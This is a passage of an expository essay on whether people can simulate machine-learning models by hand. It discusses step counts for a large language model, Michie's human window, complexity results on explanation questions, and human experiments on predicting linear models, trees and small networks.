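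Mistral Large 4 is an open-weight language model, so anyone can download its parameters. It is a mixture of experts, meaning it contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Mistral (2026), its developer, lists 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for each token. As with the decision tree, any one prediction uses only a small part of the model. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiply-add per token, which gives the 52 billion steps in the table.

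This estimate is too low because it leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones and covers only one token. The model also has to process the question, so for a 20-token question, a person taking 10 seconds a step would need about 330,000 years to reach the first word of the answer. Because the weights are awkward decimals, 60 seconds a step is more realistic than 10.

Lipton allowed for several orders of magnitude of ambiguity in "reasonable". If the limit can be anywhere from one minute to one week, a range of about four orders of magnitude, a person working at 10 seconds a step could complete between 6 and 60,480 steps. The linear model with 1,000 inputs falls within this range, so whether it is simulatable depends on how much time the person has. An auditor with a free afternoon could check one prediction, but a nurse with a patient waiting could not. A single token from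 Mistral Large 4 would take 860,000 times as long as the one-week limit, or 86,000 times as long at one second a step. Lipton's ambiguity therefore matters for models of moderate size, but Mistral Large 4 is not simulatable under any limit in this range.

A limit of one week may be too strict when a great deal depends on the answer. A court, for example, might pay an expert to spend a year on one disputed prediction. In a working year of 1,760 hours, the expert could do about 634,000 multiply-adds, which is enough for a modest neural network. She would need another 82,000 such years to finish computing the token.

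### Calculators, teams and computers

A calculator does not change the task much. The clerk still looks up each weight, enters it and sees the result, so she is stepping through the model in Lipton's sense. Even if each weight took her only one second, she would need 1,650 years to compute the token.

A team could finish sooner, because most multiplications within a layer don't depend on each other. If the work divided perfectly, 860,000 people could calculate one token in a week. In practice they would need longer, because each layer depends on the results of the one before and people would have to pass these around. Each person would do about 60,000 multiply-adds, probably without knowing what the question was, so the team could produce the model's output without any member having simulated the model.

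It seems reasonable to say that a person is simulating a model as long as she carries out or follows each step herself, even if a tool does the arithmetic. If she could just run the model on a computer and accept the result, every model that runs would count as simulatable, and the term would not distinguish between models.

In an intermediate case, a computer does all the sums and shows her only the output of each unit. If each unit adds up 5,000 products, the 52 billion multiply-adds produce about 10 million outputs, which she could read at one per second in 120 days. She would have watched the calculation at a coarser level, trusting the computer for every sum. She could also check a random sample of the multiply-adds. If she recalculates 300 in 50 minutes and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the steps are wrong, but nearly 520 million could still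 be wrong. Such checks can help find a faulty computer, but they don't amount to working through the model.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that matter for knowledge of the process. It is essentially epistemically opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. If every multiply-add is relevant, Mistral Large 4 is essentially opaque to any human being, because working through them all would take 16,500 years. Someone who hopes to understand the model through a short description of its main mechanisms would deny that every multiply-add is relevant. Humphreys's definition allows for this view, whereas Lipton's requires every calculation. The two definitions can also give different results for small models. The clerk who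 computes the loan score with its inputs renamed A, B and C knows every step, but if the meaning of the inputs is relevant, the process is still opaque to her. It is not essentially opaque, because the bank could tell her what the letters stand for.

### Memory against calculation in chess endgames

Researchers discussed the difference between executing a program and understanding it long before Lipton wrote about simulatability. The British computer scientist Donald Michie used chess endgames to study this difference. *Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985) describes a program for the ending of king and queen against king and rook, which Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented in 1977. Thompson had the computer work backwards through all four million positions and store the best move for each in a table.

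The side with the queen can win from almost every starting position, and chess masters can usually do so against any human opponent. As van Emden and Vellino recount in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, tried to demonstrate the win against Thompson's table and repeatedly failed. They wanted to know the main ideas behind its defence, but the table contained only a move for each position, and Thompson couldn't supply the ideas either.

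A person could still use the table. If it were printed in order, like a telephone directory, she could find any position in at most 22 comparisons by repeatedly halving the part left to search. At 10 seconds per comparison, she would have the best move in under four minutes. Like the decision tree of depth 20, the table is quick to use for any one answer but far too large to take in as a whole.

The opposite approach is to store only the rules of chess and search every sequence of moves to the end of the game. This program is short enough for a person to read and check, but they could not run it in their head, because the search soon exceeds what they can remember. Michie called this program human-intelligible but not human-executable, while the table is the reverse.

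Other programs fall between these two, using some memory and some calculation. One kind groups positions by features that a player would recognise and gives a move for each group. Another divides the endgame into smaller goals, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and searches only far enough to reach the next goal. Michie's human window is the range of programs that people can both execute and understand. He considered it an open question whether a given task has such a range. *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (Michie, 1982) treats intelligibility to the user as a further goal of machine learning, alongside more accurate, more plentiful, cheaper and faster information.

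Michie thought this mattered because people have to supervise programs. In one of his examples, from the 1970s, the Dutch company Hoogovens put a computer in charge of the rollers in a steel mill and kept operators to override it if something went wrong. The operators could not understand what the computer was doing and were tempted to intervene when it was working well. Once they had learned to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when they should have. Being able to calculate the roller speeds by hand would have helped them little if the calculation took longer than the steel took to pass through the mill, or if the result did not help them understand why the speeds were right.

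Van Emden and Vellino connect the human window with John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. They simplify the instructions to a table of replies and argue that such a table is possible for a chess endgame but not for conversation. Even if each entry covers only 50 words from a vocabulary of 1,024, there are 1,024⁵⁰ = 2⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences. Because language is predictable, they assume that texts can be compressed to a quarter of their length, and they divide the number of entries by four. They should have divided the exponent by four, which leaves 2¹²⁵, or about 4 × 10³⁷, entries. Their conclusion still holds, since no computer could store a table of that size either.

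By comparison, a language model with 1.05 trillion parameters is extremely compact, but it requires 52 billion multiply-adds per token. It has far too many parameters for a person to read and needs far too many calculations for them to do, so saving memory has not brought it any closer to what a person could work through.

### The cognitive window

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, tried to quantify a similar idea by asking when a machine-learned rule helps people perform a task. Their cognitive window has two limits. They predict that a rule will do harm if learning it requires searching through more possible rules than people can manage, and that it will bring no benefit if applying it takes as much mental effort as solving the problem from more basic knowledge. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022)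 traces the idea back to Michie's balance between storage and calculation.

For the search limit, they count the possible rule sets as

size = mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

where n is the number of clauses (single if-then statements), m the number of clause templates, p the number of available concepts and j the largest number of conditions in a clause. With four templates, two concepts and two conditions per clause, a set of four clauses has 4⁴ × 2¹² = 1,048,576 possibilities. Each further clause multiplies that by 32. The effort of applying a rule is a count of the symbols that a person must handle on the way to an answer. A noughts-and-crosses board costs 10, one for the board itself and one for each square, and generating a legal move from a given board costs 34 in one of their examples.

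They tested the limits with a disguised version of noughts and crosses, in which players captured territories on islands. A program had learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The two-move rule used a shortcut, which was to choose a move that left the player with two pairs that each threatened to win and the opponent with none. Both groups of participants saw example positions with the correct moves, and one group also received the program's rules as text and pictures.

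Among 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group, seeing the program's rules improved play in positions that could be won in two moves. The rules made no clear difference in one-move positions, where the program's rule offered no shortcut, and participants who had seen them became worse at three-move positions. The three-move rule had seven clauses when written out in full. Participants' descriptions of their own strategies suggested that they could manage only two clauses, or four in a smaller group of students.

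The pattern fits the proposed window, but the evidence is thin. Ai and colleagues selected the 58 from 90 participants because their initial scores were neither very high nor very low. They estimated the limits of two and four clauses from the same experiments they then used to support the theory. The comparison among students involved only nine people, seven with the rules and two without. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect.

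Participants in the experiment studied the rules briefly and then had to choose moves without them, so a long rule strained their memory. With the rule on paper in front of them, they might have applied all seven clauses correctly. The cognitive window is therefore more relevant to Murdoch and colleagues' requirement that people simulate a model internally than to Lipton's requirement that they step through it. A seven-clause rule takes few steps compared with most models in the table, but it was apparently too long for people to learn in a short session.

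### Questions about a prediction

Someone who has calculated a prediction may still want to know what would change it or which inputs were responsible for it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes comparing types of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer such questions. It covers only models with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output.

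Suppose a bank gives 3 points for late payments, 2 for high debt, 1 for a recent move and 1 for having no savings, and refuses anyone with 4 points or more. An applicant with late payments, high debt and a recent move has 6 points. Barceló and colleagues would ask the following questions about this case.

- What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? Without the late payments she would have 3 points, so one change is enough.
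- What is the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set of her facts that settles the decision whatever the others are? Late payments and high debt give 5 points between them, so these two suffice. No single fact does.
- Is a proposed set of facts sufficient? Late payments alone are not, because they give only 3 points.
- If we fix some of the facts, how many combinations of the others lead to a refusal? With late payments fixed, the other three facts have eight combinations, and seven of them lead to a refusal.

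These questions are easy to answer for four inputs, since there are only 16 possible applicants. Complexity theory describes how the worst-case work grows as the model gets larger. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds a solution in polynomial time, and most researchers believe there isn't one. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample instead. Problems complete for Σ₂ᵖ are harder still, because they combine a search for a candidate with a hard check on each candidate. The class #P covers counting problems, such as finding the number of combinations that lead to a refusal.

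| Task | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate one prediction | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Find the smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a proposed reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Count the combinations | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

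The decision diagrams in the table generalise decision trees by letting branches rejoin, but no path tests the same input twice. A perceptron is a linear model with a threshold, such as the bank's score. Its smallest sufficient reason is easy to find because each fact contributes a fixed number of points, so a computer can sort the facts by contribution and start with the largest. In a tree, the contributions aren't fixed, so although a computer can check any one set of facts quickly, it may have to try a huge number of sets. In a multilayer network, even checking one set is hard.

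Barceló and colleagues conclude that trees and linear models are both more interpretable than multilayer networks in this sense, but that neither is more interpretable than the other overall. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder for trees than for linear models, while counting is easier. Counting is hard for linear models only when their weights are large or very precise. It becomes manageable when the weights are small whole numbers, like those in the bank's score, but for multilayer networks it stays hard even with such weights.

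They also compared shallow and deep networks. The usual complexity classes do not separate the two, because the questions are already hard for networks with a small, fixed number of layers. Using a finer classification and an unproven but plausible assumption, they showed that finding the smallest change is strictly easier for certain networks with 6 layers than for those with 36. The result requires weights with few digits and does not cover smaller differences in depth, such as 6 layers against 7.

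The first row of the table matters most for simulatability. Making a prediction takes little computation in all three classes, because a computer only has to follow one path or perform about one multiply-add per weight. Barceló and colleagues rely on this in their proof about the smallest input change that alters a multilayer network's output, where a computer guesses a changed input and quickly runs the model to check whether the output is different. Their theory ranks models by how hard it is to answer questions about a prediction, so it cannot show that a network is harder to step through than a linear model.

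The ranking also compares whole classes of models, and questions about a particular network may still be easy to answer. For example, the small network with three inputs and two hidden units needs eight multiply-adds per prediction. If its inputs are yes/no facts, there are only eight cases. A person could calculate all of them in about 11 minutes, at 10 seconds per multiply-add, and then answer every question in the table by looking at the results.

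A polynomial-time method can still take too many steps for a person to follow. To find the smallest change to an input that would alter a decision tree's result, Barceló and colleagues' method starts at the leaves and works back through every test. The full tree of depth 20 has more than a million tests, which would take about four months without a break at 10 seconds each. The applicant could calculate her own result in a little over three minutes, but she would need a computer to find the smallest change that would alter it.

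Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one, and they acknowledge that their results depend on the questions they chose and on considering the worst case. Those questions may be easier to answer for the models people actually use.

### Results since 2020

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, looked for a set of inputs that settles every decision a model could make, instead of just one. For linear models, this global question is harder than the local one. Suppose a bank gives 6, 4, 2 and 1 points for four facts and again refuses anyone with 4 or more. The first three facts always give an even total, so the last one can raise a total of 2 to 3 but never to 4. It therefore never affects a decision, even though its weight is positive. With many inputs and large weights, finding out whether an input ever affects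 a decision means searching for combinations of weights with particular sums, which makes the global question coNP-complete.

For trees and multilayer networks, it is easier to find the inputs that settle all of a model's decisions than the inputs that settle one. A single decision may have an enormous number of minimal sets of inputs that settle it, but Bassan and colleagues proved that only one minimal set settles all of a model's decisions. For a tree, a computer can find that set in polynomial time, whereas finding the smallest set that settles one decision is NP-complete. With a linear model, by contrast, it may be easy to find what settles the decision on one applicant but hard to find what settles the bank's whole policy.

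Some other questions about decision trees are hard even for a computer. A computer can quickly find an exact reason for a tree's output from which no fact can be dropped, although a smaller reason may exist. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reviews results showing that this task becomes NP-hard if the reason only has to hold with a stated probability, such as 95%. *ExplAIner* (2026) presents a language for asking questions about classifiers and proves that some questions in it are harder still. Under a standard assumption, a computer could not answer them for decision trees in polynomial time even if it had instant answers to NP problems.

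Additive models, which calculate a separate contribution for each input and add them up, keep some of the advantages of linear models. If a small neural network calculates each contribution, a computer can find the smallest sufficient reason by repeatedly calling a network-checking program, and the number of calls grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) shows that this advantage disappears once each small network can take several inputs. Finding the smallest reason then becomes as hard as for general neural networks, even if the number of inputs per network is kept below some fixed limit. The theorem doesn't show that two inputs per network are enough to cause the difficulty.

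Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks often look for a circuit, a part of the network that suffices for one specified behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that finding one by exhaustive search is computationally intractable. A network with only 100 connections has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets of them, so researchers need approximate methods. A circuit may be small enough for a person to work through even if no person, and no computer using exhaustive search, could have found it.

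### Rewriting a network as a tree

Converting a neural network into a decision tree might avoid these difficulties, since trees are quick to follow. Exact conversions exist for networks whose hidden units use ReLU, a function that replaces negative sums with zero. Each hidden unit is either on and passes its sum forward, or off and passes zero. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to a single linear formula. A tree can therefore test whether each unit is on, in order, and hold the appropriate formula at each leaf. The set of inputs that share a formula is called a linear region.

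The trouble is that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers. For an input x between 0 and 1, two ReLU units can produce

t(x) = 2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − ½)

This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1, so it has two straight pieces. Adding a second layer of the same kind makes the output rise and fall twice, which gives four pieces. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces. With 20 layers, the network has 40 hidden units and 1,048,576 pieces. A network with all 40 units in one hidden layer could have at most 41.

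A person can calculate the 20-layer network's output with 80 multiply-adds, in about 13 minutes. The equivalent tree is a full tree of depth 20, like the one in the table of hand-calculation times, with a different formula at each leaf. To use it, a person checks whether x is below ½, then whether t(x) is, and so on for 20 checks. This would take under four minutes with the finished tree, including calculating the answer, but someone would first have to work out more than a million formulas.

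The tree saves time here only because the network has a single input. With many inputs, each test in the tree is a weighted sum of all of them, so if the hidden layers are as wide as the input, following one path takes about as many multiply-adds as the forward pass. The conversion leaves the work for one prediction roughly the same and can make the model enormously larger, so it helps with neither subtype of simulatability.

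A trained network may have far fewer linear regions than the maximum, and removing branches that no input can reach would shrink its tree. But the tests would still be weighted sums whose coefficients combine weights from several layers, and a reader would understand them no better than the hidden units. Large language models also multiply some intermediate results together, so they do not generally divide into linear regions, and this exact conversion does not apply to them.

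Converting a network with yes/no inputs into an ordinary tree, which tests one input at a time, would make some of Barceló and colleagues' questions solvable in polynomial time. But the time is polynomial in the size of the tree, and with 100 inputs the tree could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ leaves, which is more than a computer could store.

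## Experiments in which people were given the whole model

We can use a step count to estimate how long a careful clerk would need to work through a model, but not to tell whether ordinary people would get the right answer. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested this on 1,000 people recruited online. They gave each participant a complete model and an input, and asked for the model's output. They then changed one number in the input slightly and asked for the new output. Their motivating example is a defence lawyer who may want to check a client's machine-learned risk score and argue about how much a small change in the client's record would alter it.

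### Worksheets for three kinds of model

Each participant worked on a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. The tree was an ordinary diagram. For the logistic regression, participants filled in a worksheet with one line per input. They multiplied each input by the weight printed beside it, added up the results and a constant, and put the total t into the formula

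1 / (1 + 2.7⁻ᵗ)

Participants answered yes if the result was above 0.5 and no if it was below. A note on the worksheet explained how to type the formula into Google's search bar, so they didn't have to calculate powers by hand. The network's worksheet used the same layout for every unit, with one page per layer.

Slack and colleagues used synthetic data to keep participants from relying on what they already knew. The inputs were two, three or five numbers labelled with letters, and the data were simple enough for every model to classify the test cases perfectly. They also planned a version with ten inputs but dropped it because some people in the pilot studies took a very long time.

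One worksheet reproduced in the paper has the inputs a = −85 and b = −17. For the first hidden unit, the participant multiplies −85 by −2.42 to get 205.7, multiplies −17 by 0, and adds the constant 0.84, which makes 206.54. If a unit's total is negative, it outputs zero. The network has three of these units, then three more that each take the first three units' outputs as inputs, and then a final sum, for a total of 18 multiply-adds. However, the paper's text describes a network with a single hidden layer of three units, which would need only nine. Participants probably saw the version in the worksheet, but the paper does not confirm this.

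Participants had at least a high-school education and received $3.50 each. At the end, the researchers asked them whether they had really tried, and promised to pay them regardless of their answer. The analysis covers the 930 people who said yes and correctly answered a simple addition question.

### Right answers and lucky guesses

Half of the correct outputs were yes and half were no, so someone who guessed would be right half the time. To estimate how many people worked out the output, suppose that a share k of them did so and that everyone else tossed a coin. The share of right answers is then k + (1 − k)/2, which gives

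k = 2 × share right − 1

| Model | First input right, of 930 | Corrected for guessing | Changed input right, of 930 | Corrected for guessing | Both right, of 930 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 | 54% | 719 | 55% | 594 |
| Logistic regression | 592 | 27% | 579 | 25% | 425 |
| Neural network | 556 | 20% | 499 | 7% | 337 |

The correction is crude because it treats every wrong answer as a guess, when some may come from errors in calculation. If nobody guessed and every wrong answer came from such an error, then 77% of participants worked out the tree's output, not 54%. A yes/no answer can also hide mistakes. A participant who gets a total of 12 instead of 21 will still correctly answer yes, so the share who got every step right may be lower than the figures in the table.

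Slack and colleagues concluded that all three models were simulatable because participants did better than chance on the first input by a statistically significant margin. This is a weak requirement, since a group can do better than chance even if most of its members cannot do the task. By the estimate above, about four in five participants either could not work out the network's output or did not bother to. They earned the same for a wrong answer as for a right one, so they presumably took less care than a lawyer checking a client's score would.

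The results for the two worksheets are surprisingly close. About 20% of people seem to have managed the network, and after correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found no clear difference between the two models on the first input. The logistic regressions had three inputs on average and so needed about three multiply-adds, while a network like the one reproduced needs 18 or more. If a fixed share of people had gone wrong at each multiplication, and three multiplications had left 27% of them on track, then 18 would have left fewer than one in a thousand. The similar results suggest that most people who failed did so because of something both worksheets had in common, such as multiplying negative decimals, using the final formula, or having to fill in a worksheet at all. The final formula was unnecessary, because its result is above 0.5 exactly when the total, t, is positive, so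 anyone who knew this could have read the answer off the total.

### Changing one input

When asked about the changed input, participants could see their earlier working but had no blanks for a new calculation. They spent much less time on this question than on the first. Slack and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were reasoning about the change instead of running the model again.

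Such reasoning can be quite easy. On the reproduced worksheet, a changes from −85 to −89. Before the change, the three units in the second layer all had negative totals, so they output zeros and the final total was the constant −4.78. The total of one of these units doesn't depend on its inputs. The other two have negative weights on the first-layer units that are switched on, and the change increases those units' outputs, so their totals become more negative. All three totals stay negative, so the answer is still no. A participant could see this from the signs alone, but only by keeping track of how the units in one layer feed the next.

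Most participants apparently could not do this. They gave 499 right answers out of 930 for networks, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance, so they concluded that networks fail this second test. The researchers reported a p-value of 0.78 after multiplying it by 28, the number of tests they considered, to guard against finding differences by luck. Before this correction, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this far from 50% if everyone were guessing) was about 0.03, so there may have been a small effect.

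The number who got both answers right also suggests some ability. Of the 556 people who were right about the network's first output, 337 (61%) were also right about the second, compared with 162 (43%) of the 374 who were wrong about the first. If everyone had guessed or repeated their first answer, both figures should have been close to 50%, because the change reversed the output in half the cases. Some participants seem to have been able to tell whether the change reversed the output, in which case those who started from a wrong answer would then have given another wrong answer.

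For trees, participants did as well on the changed input as on the first. The diagram was still in front of them and they could follow a new path in a few seconds, so the second question was another short simulation. For the network, participants instead had to predict the result of a calculation that they had no room to repeat.

### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues wanted a measure that would predict how well people do on any type of model. They chose the number of operations a computer performs when it runs the model on a given input. To count these, they rewrote the three models in plain Python and had a program record each arithmetic operation and true/false test as the model ran.

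Each level of a decision tree adds three operations: the computer looks up a number, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and makes the comparison. The leaf adds two more, so an input that ends at depth 5 takes 17 operations and one that ends at depth 10 takes 32. A person looking at a diagram sees at once whether a box is a leaf, so the count doesn't exactly measure human effort. But it grows with the length of the path, so it can differ between two inputs to the same tree. It therefore fits the second of Lipton's two subtypes of simulatability, which is based on the computation for a single prediction.

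The researchers preregistered two predictions, that people would take longer and that they would make more mistakes as the operation count rose. The prediction about time clearly held across the three models. Some participants needed more than 30 minutes to simulate a network, although the researchers had expected the entire survey to take 20 to 30 minutes. If the network had 18 to 27 multiply-adds, as the worksheet implies for two to five inputs, the slowest participants took more than a minute for each. The researchers suspect that people kept going only because they feared losing their pay, and conclude that networks are not simulatable when time is short.

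The second prediction held clearly only for trees, where accuracy fell as paths got longer. The logistic regressions and networks showed no clear trend. The counts for those two types covered a narrower range than the counts for trees, and some participants may not have understood the worksheets, which would have hidden any effect of length.

Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations, because participants consistently failed on the largest networks. They say this tentatively, since no tree or logistic regression in the experiment had a similar count. The operation counts of the logistic regressions and the networks did not overlap, so the failures may have come from the number of operations or from something particular to networks, such as having to carry results from one layer to the next. Comparing a network with a linear model that needs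 the same number of operations could separate the two explanations, but the researchers left out linear models that large because they would have been too big to display.

Even if the limit is roughly right, it concerns single predictions, and a full tree of depth 20 would pass with only 62 operations.

Lage and colleagues found a similar pattern with decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. Slack and colleagues report that Lage's group ran six studies with 150 people each, in which participants worked out a model's output, checked a proposed output, or considered a changed input. More complex rules made people slower, but the studies found no significant connection between complexity and accuracy. People who can take as long as they like may avoid mistakes by slowing down, so experimenters who record only the number of right answers could miss the difficulty.

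### Operations that are harder than others

A cosine is harder to work out than an addition, but an operation count treats them as equal. The survey behind *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* gives an idea of how much this matters. The researchers generated 1,000 random formulas with up to four variables and put questions about them online. They advertised the survey to students and staff at their institutions, on Twitter, and in a Reddit forum about mathematics, and received 334 responses. Each respondent answered eight multiple-choice questions, four on simulatability and four on decomposability.

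In one simulatability question, respondents had to choose the nearest value of

(5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14)

for x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28. The top is 41, and the bottom is the cosine of 3.14, which is very nearly −1, so the answer is −41. Someone who recognises 3.14 as π can do this without a calculator. Other simulatability questions asked for the right graph of a formula, which requires a sense of its overall shape and little or no calculation.

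The decomposability questions were about how a formula behaves as one variable changes. For example, respondents had to say whether 5 times the square root of sin(x − 3.14) is bounded and always defined for x between −1 and 1. It is bounded, because a sine never exceeds 1. But it is not always defined, because the sine is negative for positive x and so has no real square root. Respondents had to think about a whole range of inputs, because working through the formula for a single value would not have been enough.

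Since the same people answered both kinds of question, the survey could have shown whether those who calculate well also understand the parts. Unfortunately, the paper pools all 2,672 answers and gives no separate results, on the assumption that the two properties are equally good stand-ins for interpretability. It also combines the share of right answers with respondents' confidence, by multiplying one by the other. The researchers then fitted a linear model to predict this score, as a percentage, from four features of a formula:

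score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations

Size is the total number of variables, constants and operations. Non-arithmetic operations include sines, cosines and roots, and the last term is the number of times one of them is applied directly to the result of another. Adding one more variable to a formula adds one operation and two to the size, which lowers the score by 0.9 points. In the formula above, taking the sine of x₂ − 3.14 before taking the cosine also adds only one operation, but it lowers the score by 0.2 + 0.5 + 3.4 + 4.5 = 8.6 points, more than nine times as much.

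The fitted weights are rough, because the researchers merged the answers into 73 data points and the model accounts for only about half of the variation in the score. Most respondents also probably liked mathematics more than the average loan applicant does. Still, the direction of the result is plausible, and it suggests that the number of operations can indicate human effort only when the models being compared use similar operations. A tree's comparisons are not similar to a network's multiplications of decimals, which is another reason to doubt that 100 operations is a limit for every kind of model.

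The researchers then used the score in an automatic search for formulas that fit data. Compared with a search that preferred short formulas, theirs often found more accurate ones, which tended to be longer but had fewer sines and cosines. They describe these formulas as arguably easier to interpret, but they did not test them on people.

### Estimating a model's price for an apartment

Slack and colleagues led participants through every operation, whereas someone who uses a model at work may just look at the formula and make a rough estimate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied this second situation in four experiments with 3,800 people in total, and published a revised account in 2021. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of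 New York with the help of a linear model, which in its simplest version was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

An apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet comes to $1,015,000, which the researchers rounded to $1.0 million. A second version of the model kept the weights for bathrooms and floor area and added six features, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Except for one unusual apartment, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only which features the model used. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, so almost any difference between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

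In the first experiment, 1,250 people studied ten apartments with the model's predictions and the actual prices. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth group estimated prices without a model. The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and all prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused people. The averages in the following table come from the 2021 version by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues and leave out the last two apartments, which were deliberately unusual.

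| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction, New York prices | The same, prices divided by ten | Gap between own estimate and the model's, New York prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $12,000 | $155,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $20,000 | $144,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $26,000 | $164,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $22,000 | $151,000 |

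People who could see the small model's weights guessed its predictions best, as the researchers had expected, but their average error was still $132,000. Anyone who worked out the formula correctly would have been within $50,000 of the displayed price, since rounding to the nearest $100,000 can't change a price by more than that. A good many participants must therefore have estimated by eye or made mistakes, although the calculation takes only two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction.

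People who saw the weights of the eight-feature model did worst of the four groups in both experiments, even though they had everything they needed to calculate each prediction exactly. People who couldn't see any weights had only the examples to go on, but did somewhat better. This model takes eight multiply-adds, so it is simulatable on almost any reading of Lipton's definition, but that doesn't mean people will simulate it when nobody makes them. A long formula may even distract them from the rough sense of prices that they would otherwise use.

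Some participants also seemed to have learned the small model. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated the price of each new apartment before they saw the model's prediction. Those who had been working with the visible two-feature model gave estimates closer to its predictions than other participants did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that they remembered from earlier apartments how much value the model assigned to a bathroom and a square foot. This is close to what Murdoch and colleagues mean by simulating a model internally, but a formula with only two weights is one of the easiest cases.

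### Using the predictions and catching the mistakes

Being able to predict a model did not help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, participants who saw the small model's weights stayed no closer to its predictions than those who saw the eight-feature model without weights. If anything, participants who saw weights deviated slightly more from the model's predictions in the first experiment. Participants with a model had average price errors between $232,000 and $248,000, compared with $331,000 for those without one. The model's own average error was below $180,000, so people would have done better to copy its predictions than to adjust them.

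Participants who could see the model's weights corrected a badly wrong prediction less than those who could not, in both the first and the second experiment. To produce such a prediction, the researchers used the high value that the model puts on bathrooms. They invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet, which the model priced at $1,516,000, including $1,050,000 for the bathrooms. The invented apartment had no true price, but the prediction was clearly too high.

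The other unusual apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. People without a model made smaller errors on it than people with one, and among those with a model, seeing the weights made the estimates worse.

In the third experiment, 999 people priced all twelve apartments on their own before they saw the model, and then had a chance to revise. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction as a share of the distance between that prediction and the person's first price. People with the visible two-feature model moved no further than those with the hidden eight-feature model. This time, though, the groups with visible weights were no worse at correcting the model's predictions for the unusual apartments.

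Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be true. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their own estimates. Those who had accurately guessed the model's excessive price may have stuck too close to it, while those who could not see the weights had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would adjust for the odd layout. The second explanation is information overload. People who were busy with the weights may not have noticed that a one-bedroom apartment had three bathrooms, whereas in the third experiment they had already looked at each apartment without a model beside it.

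In the fourth experiment, the researchers removed the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Half of the 800 participants received a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights priced the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million on average, compared with $1.32 million for people who did not. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million. The results were similar for an even smaller apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

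So the guessing step cannot be the whole explanation, and the result fits the idea that the weights drew attention away from the apartment. But two weights and a constant are not much information to be overloaded by. The visible arithmetic may instead have made the price look justified, since three bathrooms at $350,000 each come to more than a million dollars. A warning about the bathrooms would weaken that justification as well as attract attention. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record how participants reasoned, a limitation that means we cannot tell which explanation is right.

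### Following a procedure and understanding a model

The inputs in Slack and colleagues' experiment were meaningless letters, so a correct answer showed only that participants, like the bank clerk with inputs A, B and C, could carry out a displayed procedure. Slack and colleagues partly accept this, saying that a model should not count as interpretable if people fail their two tasks, but that success does not prove very much.

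The apartment experiments did use meaningful inputs, and the people who best predicted the small model's output were also more likely to accept its worst mistake. They knew what the formula would produce but apparently did not question whether another bathroom in a tiny apartment is worth $350,000. Calculating a model's output by hand may help people understand it in other settings, but these experiments give no reason to expect it to do so automatically.

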